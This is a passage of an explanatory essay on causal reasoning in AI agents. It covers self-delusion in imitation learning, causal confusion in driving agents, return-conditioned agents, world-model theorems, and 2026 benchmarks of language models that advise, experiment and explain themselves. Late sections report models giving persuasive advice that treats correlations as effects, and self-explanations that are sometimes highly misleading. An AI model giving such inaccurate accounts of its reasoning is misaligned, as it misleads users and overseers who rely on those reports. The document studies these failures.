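*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the failure with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

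Let θ be the box with the prize, A the box someone opens and O what they find. A model trained on the records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The answer is correct for the expert.

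Now the model plays the game itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it puts its own choice into the same formula, the result is again 1. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, but half the time the box will contain a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The location of the prize is a confounder in the records, because it determines both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. It has no influence on the model's choice, which is an intervention. The model picks box 1 with the same probability k wherever the prize is, so

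P(θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (k × 1/2) / (k × 1/2 + k × 1/2) = 1/2

The chance of finding the prize is therefore also 1/2. The model can learn where the prize is by looking inside the box, but not from its own choice of box.

The two calculations give the same result when no hidden confounder affects both the action and what follows. If the model could see where the prize was before choosing, P(O | θ, A) would equal P(O | θ, do(A)). The results are also nearly the same when the model's other observations reveal almost everything the expert knew.

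The records alone don't show which calculation to use. Suppose that, instead of an expert finding the prize, a host always put it in whichever box the player had picked. The records would look identical, but choosing box 1 would guarantee that the prize was there.

In a longer game, a self-delusion can survive evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that copies the expert starts with a 20% probability that any given machine is the best. The table shows how that probability changes for a machine after the model plays it once:

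| How the model treats its own choice | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like an expert's choice | 33% | 82% |
| As an intervention | 8% | 43% |

In the first row, even a loss makes the model more confident in the machine. The expert is six times as likely to play the best machine as any other, which outweighs the evidence of one loss. The model therefore tends to repeat its early choices. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, it settled on the wrong machine, and in one of those it played that machine 19 times and won only five rounds. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried several machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

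### When a model reads its own text

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next step. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". When a person writes that Maxwell is the author, the statement is good evidence, because that person probably knew. If the model gives its own guess the same weight, it will go on to write as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

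Ortega and colleagues add that training later models on such text will reinforce the error. Both papers suggest that self-delusion contributes to the false statements language models make, but neither measures how much it contributes in a full-sized model.

Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train an agent without this fault. The agent predicts the expert's action, then takes its own. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the agent assigns to that action. The game continues from the agent's action, so the agent learns what an expert would do after a choice the expert did not make.

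This method requires an expert who is present during training. With only records, it fails as soon as the agent picks a different action from the one in the record, because the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another record that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021 and pointed out that even a dataset of every possible game would not solve it.

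### Copying an effect of the expert's action

Extra information can also mislead an agent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking usually continues for a while, so the light predicts braking in the next moment very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrians and cars ahead, and drives well.

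This is close to the self-delusion in the box game. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the danger on the road as a confounder that makes the expert brake, which turns on the light. When the network drives, the light shows only whether the network itself has just braked.

Testing the network on further recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team's experiment, which trained agents to drive in the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One agent received information about the car's recent path and the other did not:

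| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The agent with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in several standard tests, including the video game Pong. These agents either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never caught up.

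One remedy is to train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then use intervention to find out which subset it should use. Versions of the network that use different subsets take turns acting, and the highest-scoring version shows which inputs matter. Alternatively, an expert says what to do in situations where the versions disagree most.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were simple settings in which the researchers had deliberately added a misleading input. It studies a common form of the problem, in which agents learn to repeat their previous action, in more realistic settings. Its method needs only recordings, because the misleading input is known in advance to be the previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead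 identify misleading inputs by changing the state in which a system starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the expert.

Larger models still have this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines it in robots trained for many tasks, and *PerturBot* (2026) proposes a training method to stop vision-language-action models from relying on such shortcuts.

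### Mistaking luck for skill

An agent that copies every decision in its records also copies the poor ones. A popular solution is to label each record with its return, the total reward that followed. After training, a user asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action that appears most often in records with that return. The best-known agent of this kind is the Decision Transformer.

A high return can come from luck. Suppose half the people in the records put their money in an account that always paid £60, and the other half bought a lottery ticket that had a 10% chance of paying £100 and otherwise paid nothing. Everyone who received £100 had bought a ticket. An agent trained on these records and asked for a return of £100 will therefore always buy a ticket, although tickets pay only £10 on average.

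The return depends on both the action and chance, which makes it a collider. Looking only at records with a high return therefore creates a link between buying a ticket and being lucky, even though there is no hidden confounder. The agent needs the average return after an action, E[return | do(action)], but it uses the probability of the action given the return, P(action | return).

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, show that agents of this kind can fail badly whenever chance affects the results. More records do not help, because every winner will still have bought a ticket. Their solution, ESPER, groups similar records and replaces each record's return with the average for its group. In the lottery example, winners and losers would all get a label of £10, so an agent asked for the highest available return would choose the account. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues,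 in *Dichotomy of Control*, also try to separate what an agent controls from what happens by chance.

Even without luck, an agent can misjudge an action because it relies on what other people did afterwards. In a game from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The records come from people who play at random, so only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so an agent that copies winners also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But this agent would always follow a first diamond with two more and win, so starting with a diamond would be better.

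Training the agent again on its own winning games corrects this. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5 over three rounds of retraining. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite game that ends in success or failure, repeated retraining leads to the best possible strategy, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action. They also tested the method on noughts and crosses, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. When a small model went first against a random opponent, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds.

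Someone has to change the goal of the agent that buys lottery tickets. If success means receiving £100, buying a ticket is the best strategy, so retraining would not help.

### What a capable agent must have learned

These examples show that imitation can fail. However, an agent that chooses well in enough different circumstances must have acquired some causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

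In their setting, an agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible. Before it decides, someone may intervene on the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value, or by changing its value according to a rule that ignores the other variables. They may also choose at random between several such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred, or the probabilities if the choice was random, but cannot practise in the changed environment. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

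- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a treatment does not.
- The best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are. Otherwise, the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.

If the agent makes the best possible decision after every intervention of this kind, then for almost all such tasks, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

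An agent's decisions can reveal a causal model, as the hospital from the first section illustrates. An agent guesses whether a visitor has Covid, with no information about the visitor. If the hospital vaccinated everybody, 9% would be infected, so the best guess would be "not infected". Now suppose someone deliberately infects a random share q of these visitors, and the agent knows q. The infected share becomes q + (1 − q) × 9%, which reaches 50% when q is about 45%. An agent that always makes the best guess must switch to "infected" at that point, so an observer who sees the switch can calculate the original 9%. A similar test with nobody vaccinated would give 91%. Silencing every cough would not move the switching point, which shows that coughing has no effect on infection.

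The first assumption excludes agents whose actions change the outcome, which are the ones that matter most for advice. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that act repeatedly and pursue many goals. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
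- the agent has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of their results never change;
- the agent sees the complete state of the environment and does not choose at random.

A goal can consist of up to n steps that the agent has to achieve in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

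|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 1/2 and δ is 10%, the estimate is within 0.11 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and within about 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. An observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues. If an agent pursues goals only for the next step, the observer may learn nothing useful about these probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is perfect at reaching those goals.

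Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Someone may know that turning a knob on an espresso machine raises both the boiler pressure and the gauge reading. They can then use the knob to reach any pressure or reading they want. But they can't tell from this alone which one affects the other, so they can't predict what would happen if somebody moved the needle by hand.

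The 2025 theorem also avoids the difficulty in the box game by assuming the agent sees the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and allows agents that choose partly at random, although their choices give a less accurate estimate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems about what agents need to know to make good decisions under uncertainty.

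These theorems apply to agents that perform well across a very large set of interventions or goals. Good results on a few tests do not establish that a particular language model performs this well, so the theorems do not show that it has learned what its actions do. They also show only that an agent's choices contain information about the effects of its actions, not that the agent uses this information to plan or would report it correctly when asked for advice.

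Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn to cope with all these interventions if its training data are not enough to determine the causal model. So whether it can learn this from records depends on what the records contain.

### What trial and error adds to reading

An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own records. If the agent in the box game opens boxes at random 100 times, it will find about 50 prizes, and a model retrained on those games will learn that the chance of a prize is 1/2. Nothing hidden could have influenced both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, so in these records P(O | A) equals P(O | do(A)), as in a randomised trial. The agent also sees what happens after bad choices, which are missing from the records of an expert who never makes them.

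Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten were always the same, but those of the last five changed in every game. The experts in the records knew the whole code, so a model trained on them expected the lock to open after it had set the last five switches, even though it could only guess their positions. A measure of the gap between the model's expectations and reality fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the researchers retrained the model on its own games, including its failures.

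Retraining only slightly increased how often the model opened the lock, from about 16% of the time to 17%. The model still had no way to determine the last five positions, but its predictions had become more realistic. The experts' records also helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock just 0.05% of the time.

Many AI assistants go through a similar process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between a model's answers determine how the model changes. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this improves assistants partly by reducing self-delusion. However, the feedback has to reflect whether the answer was right. If the people judging the answer do not know who wrote the paper, they cannot correct the guess that Maxwell did.

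Trial and error teaches an agent only about the situations it tries, and a medical system cannot try harmful treatments to see what they do. An adviser also doesn't control who takes its advice, so those people's hidden traits, such as determination, can still distort what it learns from the results.

Learning to predict text may be a poor way to learn the effects of actions. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models trained on a fixed collection of text capture correlations, P(Y | X), while a system that acts needs to know the effects of its actions, P(Y | do(X)). They still see text as a useful source of knowledge about the world, and they turned the written rules of a new game into a simulator. Agents trained by trial and error in the simulator won about 79% of the time, while language models playing from text won about 11%.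 But the trained agents also received the exact state of the game, while the language models had to track it from text, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from trial and error.

Text can also record what happened when people intervened, as in reports of randomised trials, repair manuals and programmers' accounts of what changing a line of code did. In a randomised trial, the association between treatment and recovery is the effect of the treatment, so a model can learn that effect by learning to predict the report. Some text states causal relationships directly, for example that smoking causes lung cancer. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem about the limits of records applies to purely observational data, so it does not rule out learning about effects from text like this.

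*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained only on existing data could learn strategies for discovering causes through experiments, and use them once they were able to act. Explanations in the training data helped. According to the paper, agents that also train by acting would probably still be more reliable, and it is unclear whether passive training would work as well in less simplified environments.

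A model trained on text can therefore still learn what actions do, but how well it learns this depends on what people have written. Many research papers use causal language without causal evidence, and a trial's result may not apply to the person asking for advice. Reading about experiments also doesn't remove the risk of self-delusion. A model could describe the box game perfectly, including that the expert knew where the prize was, and still make the mistake of treating its own guess as the expert's choice.

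## Do current AI agents tell correlations from effects when they advise?

Leading language models can explain confounding well when asked. An adviser also has to notice when a request rests on an unproven effect, and may have to run experiments to check whether the effect is real. Researchers tested these abilities separately in 2026, and some models that did well on one test did badly on another.

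### Raising the causal question

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) compared how four models respond to academic questions and to requests for business advice. All six scenarios involved companies adopting generative AI, and in each one the evidence was too weak to establish an effect. In one, consultants spent 40% less time writing reports after their firm introduced AI, but other changes in how they worked could have caused the drop.

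The academic version asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and decide whether they showed that AI improves efficiency. The advisory version described the same firm and asked how another company should judge whether to adopt AI. Each model answered both versions of each scenario ten times, which gave 480 answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 graded each answer 0 if it treated the correlation as an effect, 1 if it expressed a vague reservation, 2 if it named a specific alternative explanation such as a confounder, and 3 if it explained what comparison would settle whether the correlation was an effect. Okumura counted answers that scored at least 2 as cautious. In a second experiment, Okumura collected new advisory answers and followed each with one request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column shows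 how many of the incautious answers became cautious after this request.

| Model | Cautious academic answers | Cautious advisory answers | Became cautious on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

Only the report-writing scenario gave the data in both the academic and advisory versions, so these figures do not show that models generally overlook confounding when they give advice. In another scenario, the academic version reported a correlation of 0.61 between firms' spending on AI and their staff cuts. The advisory version left this out and asked only how to argue at a management meeting for using AI to reduce the workforce. Each answer came from a new conversation, so the model giving advice had never seen the data, although Okumura treats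 it as shared background. The model had no correlation to misread, though it could have questioned whether AI would let the company manage with fewer people.

The models were cautious in 34 of the 40 advisory answers about report writing, but in only 1 of the 200 answers to the other five advisory prompts. Okumura suggests that asking "How should we judge this?" invites doubt, while asking for a plan or a persuasive argument implies the decision has been made. This is plausible, but the report-writing prompt was also the only one with data, so the experiment cannot show whether the wording or the data made the models cautious. It does show that these models rarely raise the causal question when the user has neither asked about causes nor mentioned any evidence.

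The follow-up request succeeded, which shows that the models had the relevant knowledge. However, the request named the subject the grader checked for, and Okumura did not compare it with a neutral one such as "please think again". The study also had no scenario in which the evidence did establish an effect, so a model that doubted every causal claim would have got a perfect score.

Using a model as the grader is a smaller problem. Claude Opus 4.7 graded some of its own answers, but Okumura graded 50 of its advisory answers without seeing its scores and agreed with it on 90% of them. Nobody checked the academic answers or the other models' answers, but grading errors would have to be very large to explain a fall of more than 80 percentage points. The narrow range of prompts matters more. The study repeated six Japanese prompts on one topic many times, so it gives a good estimate of how the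 models respond to those prompts, but not of how they advise people in general. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

Advice can be sound without a caveat. In one prompt, a supervisor had ordered a department to adopt AI, and the user asked for an implementation plan. An inexpensive plan that the department could easily reverse would be a sensible answer even if it never mentioned confounders, because the user was not deciding whether to adopt AI. In another prompt, a company wanted its investment committee to use AI and asked how to explain the expected benefits in order to get approval. Omitting the caveat there is more serious, because whoever gives the approval may rely on the claim. The score also doesn't depend on what the model recommends, so an answer that names a confounder and then recommends adopting AI anyway counts as cautious.

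### Knowing when the data cannot give an answer

A fairer test would include some effects that the data can establish and some that they can't. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is such a test, built from invented stories, each with a table of data generated by a hidden causal model. The agent reads the story, analyses the data with code and answers questions about causes and effects. If an effect is not identified, the correct response is to abstain.

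In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome (erosion) only through the treatment (irrigation). It gives some information about the effect of irrigation, but identifying the average effect across all fields requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere.

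All twelve agents worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identified when it was not, usually because they relied on an instrument. Some agents answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a right or wrong answer, including whether to abstain. It got 96% right on an exam designed to resemble real research and 90% on a harder one. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69% and 85%, though the 69% counts refusals by its provider's safety system as failures. The weakest model got 59% and 47%. The best current agents can often recognise when data do not support a causal claim, at least when they are asked to consider this and the story they are given describes the causes.

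The agents' numerical estimates were often overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow, so a user relying on it would have roughly the right number but too much certainty.

### Choosing what to test

If an agent cannot establish an effect from the records, it may be able to run experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents experiment by asking them to repair simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose performance had dropped. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and a structural causal model that the agent cannot see.

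One greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day, although the best rate is nearly 26. Watering too rarely causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with the yield, but only because they share a hidden cause with it. Some treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Correcting the watering rate raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

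The agent can run up to 15 experiments. It can set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units, record how the system runs without interference, and analyse the results with code. The researchers assigned causal roles to the controls at random, so agents can't guess the answer from knowledge of real greenhouses. This also makes the task harder than many real investigations, where background knowledge narrows the search.

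The systems have nine kinds of causal structure, each of which defeats a different fix that someone might choose from correlations alone. The last three columns show how often each model's recommended fix worked:

| Structure | What is misleading | What a working fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded measurement looks like the cause | Changing a setting further upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
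| Selection | The records include only some of the cases | Comparing interventions instead | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points the wrong way | Moving a control in the direction that looks harmful | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | Finding that setting and its best level | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | A control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
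| Dose window | Both too little and too much do harm | Finding the best level | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Using both | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Competing causes | Each of two causes explains part of the loss | Fixing both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating the subgroups differently and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

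The figures for Opus come from 540 systems. The figures for the other two models come from three runs on 54 systems, with only six systems per structure, so small differences in those columns mean little.

To score a recommended fix â, the researchers simulate it and calculate what share of the possible improvement it achieves:

B(â) = max(0, [U(â) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)])

U is the average true outcome, ∅ means doing nothing, and a* is the best fix found by computer search. A fix works if B is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the agent would have to recommend a fix that raises the yield to about 1,005 grams. The agent must also give a causal account that names a measurement that reveals the hidden cause, lists the measurements that only look like causes, and says in which direction each relevant control acts. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the fix works and the causal account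 scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

On the set of 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were below 4%. The rates also varied by chance. In three runs on the same systems, Sol's rate was 43%, 22% and 31%.

A simple script found a working fix in 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra and 13% for a script that tried controls at random. The simple script measured each system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions, and then searched for the best level of the most promising ones. It had some advantages, such as keeping all its data in memory, and it could not explain the causes well. Its results still show that correlations can be a good guide to what to test, provided that the recommendations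 are based on experiments.

The researchers also recorded how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of systems in which a model reached each stage during its first run:

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
| Also moved it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
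| Tried a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also gave a correct causal account | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

Opus often failed because it did not test the right control or moved it the wrong way. The two GPT-6 models usually tested the right control, but about half the time they never found the right level or the second control they needed. Across all twelve models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed because they didn't recognise a fix that worked.

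Some of the failures came from poor record-keeping. At each turn, an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. Showing agents the full history raised Astra's acceptance rate from 41% to 56% but did not change Sol's. Giving Opus 30 experiments instead of 15 raised its rate from 17% to 30%.

The models' ranking almost reversed in a separate test that gave agents yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, and let them request data or experiments before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 answered 98% to 100% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96% to 100%, GPT-6 Astra 62% to 94% and Sol 66% to 92%, depending on how the researchers organised the agent's work. Gemini answered almost every causal question correctly, yet it hardly ever repaired a system when it had to work out what to ask. An organisation that chose an agent by its answers to ready-made causal questions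 could therefore choose one that investigates poorly.

### Repairing a system without finding the cause

An agent can also find a fix that works but be wrong about why it was needed. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models simulated organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. A hidden fault in each organism had pushed at least one trait outside its healthy range. The fault was either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on.

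An agent has 31 experiments in which it can raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. It must commit to a diagnosis before it tries to restore the healthy traits, so it can't base its diagnosis on which cure works. The table gives the results for 20 organisms. A diagnosis earned half marks if it named the right gene or signal but the wrong kind of fault.

| Agent | Repair score | Diagnosis score |
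|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Script that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |
| No action | 15% | – |

A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further down the causal chain can compensate for the fault. The rules of the task also explain part of the gap, since an agent could see whether a repair worked but learned only at the end whether its diagnosis was right. Each organism also has only one correct diagnosis but may have several repairs that work. The script's 70% suggests that repair was the easier task.

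A compensating repair may be good enough for someone who only needs the traits back in range today. It is a less reliable basis for further advice, because a person who is wrong about the fault may not foresee the effects of changed conditions or another treatment. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorems from the previous section, under which an agent that makes good decisions after many different interventions must have learned a causal model. A single successful repair is much weaker evidence that an agent has learned one.

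The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested have the same gap. In the production systems, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account. Opus 5.5 found a working fix in 38% of the 54 systems, but gave both a working fix and a correct account in only 17%.

### Having the evidence without using it

Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they could check whether the agents had enough evidence for a diagnosis. In 53 of the 60 organisms in their wider study, the available experiments could identify the fault. Agents that ran more experiments than usual for their model did not diagnose more accurately.

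When several faults could explain an organism's initial symptoms, agents chose an experiment that would distinguish the true fault from a rival 24% of the time, compared with 19% for random choices. In 91% of these sessions, the agent still ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis, typically followed by many more experiments. Only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct.

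One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what would be expected from the true fault than from a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still diagnosed G008, and then repaired the organism.

The 91% somewhat overstates how much the agents knew. A distinguishing experiment rules out at least one rival but not necessarily all of them, and the agents did not have the researchers' list of rivals. To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues therefore showed all seven models records of finished investigations and varied how much help they gave:

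| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

Given the predictions for each fault, the models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, some did little better than chance. Working them out requires a causal model of the organism, because the agent has to determine what the experiment would have shown if a particular gene were stuck. Qwen 3.5's results don't quite fit this explanation, since it did better when it had to name the fault without any suggestions (77%) than when it chose between two (53%).

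The models also tended to treat inconclusive results as evidence. When a result was equally compatible with both faults, they correctly called it undetermined only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result.

Successful agents had usually tested the faulty gene or signal in both directions. Agents that did so diagnosed 71% of cases correctly, compared with 4% for those that tested it in only one direction. This correlation doesn't show that testing both ways improves diagnosis, because, as Gogleva and colleagues point out, an agent that already suspects the right gene may test it more thoroughly. A script that raised and blocked every gene scored only 10% on diagnosis, so the tests alone are not enough.

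Chen and colleagues found a similar problem on their ready-made causal questions. When agents could investigate without a time limit, 35% of their wrong answers came after they had obtained strong evidence for the right one. A language model judged which evidence was strong, and it agreed with a human on 85% of a small sample.

These failures need different remedies. A reminder to think about causes helped Okumura's models, which had not done so unprompted. It would do little for an agent that is already looking for a cause but tests the wrong control, or for one that cannot work out what results to expect from each possible cause.

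### Can a model tell what would change its own answer?

A user who doubts an AI adviser's recommendation might ask what would have changed it. The reply would be a counterfactual explanation that the model generates itself, without the search that Wachter and colleagues' method uses. Such replies can be wrong even about what would have changed the model's recommendation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3, to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible sets of inputs, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every set and find the smallest change that would reverse any given prediction.

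When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, o3 always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. In 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's predicted price, it chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the suggestions the models gave did not reverse the prediction. On the income task, the average share that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

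These models are now old, and larger models seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open-weight models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. The share of edits that changed the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size. They did not test whether the edits were the smallest possible. When they told a model to identify its main reasons first, its edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important. But those edits changed the classification less often, so an explanation can become less accurate even as it becomes more convincing.

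Newer models' explanations contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from 18 leading models made it easier to predict how each model would respond to related cases. By the paper's measure, they closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. A model's own explanations helped more than those written about it by another model, even a stronger one. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people anticipate a model's answers, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers construct the test cases.

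Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool, then measured what the models did. The correlation between forecast and behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but forecasts about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The two findings are compatible because explaining an answer a model has just given is a different task from forecasting how often it will behave a certain way.

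Training may help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models on the results of prompt experiments to predict which edits would change their behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's descriptions of itself can keep up with changes in its behaviour even when the training examples stay the same. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved only narrow predictions and changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

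Even a perfect explanation of this kind would describe only how the model's prediction changes with its inputs. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model saying it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if a patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135, and suggest that such replies could help doctors and patients decide what to do. But like the insulin explanation from Wachter and colleagues, this reply does not show what treatment would achieve.

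## Which checks make advice safe enough to give?

Warning people about correlations makes them less willing to act on a model's explanations, and asking a language model to think again about causes makes it more cautious, but neither shows what effect an action has. Other checks can show this, though some take far more effort than others. It makes sense to start with the easiest, because a few minutes of thought can make a trial of several thousand people unnecessary.

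### Naming the action, the outcome and the comparison

"Increase your savings" is too vague to test, because people could do it in many ways with different effects. A lender could test a specific action, such as moving $200 into a savings account every month for a year. It could compare this with changing nothing by counting how many people miss a payment in each case over the following two years.

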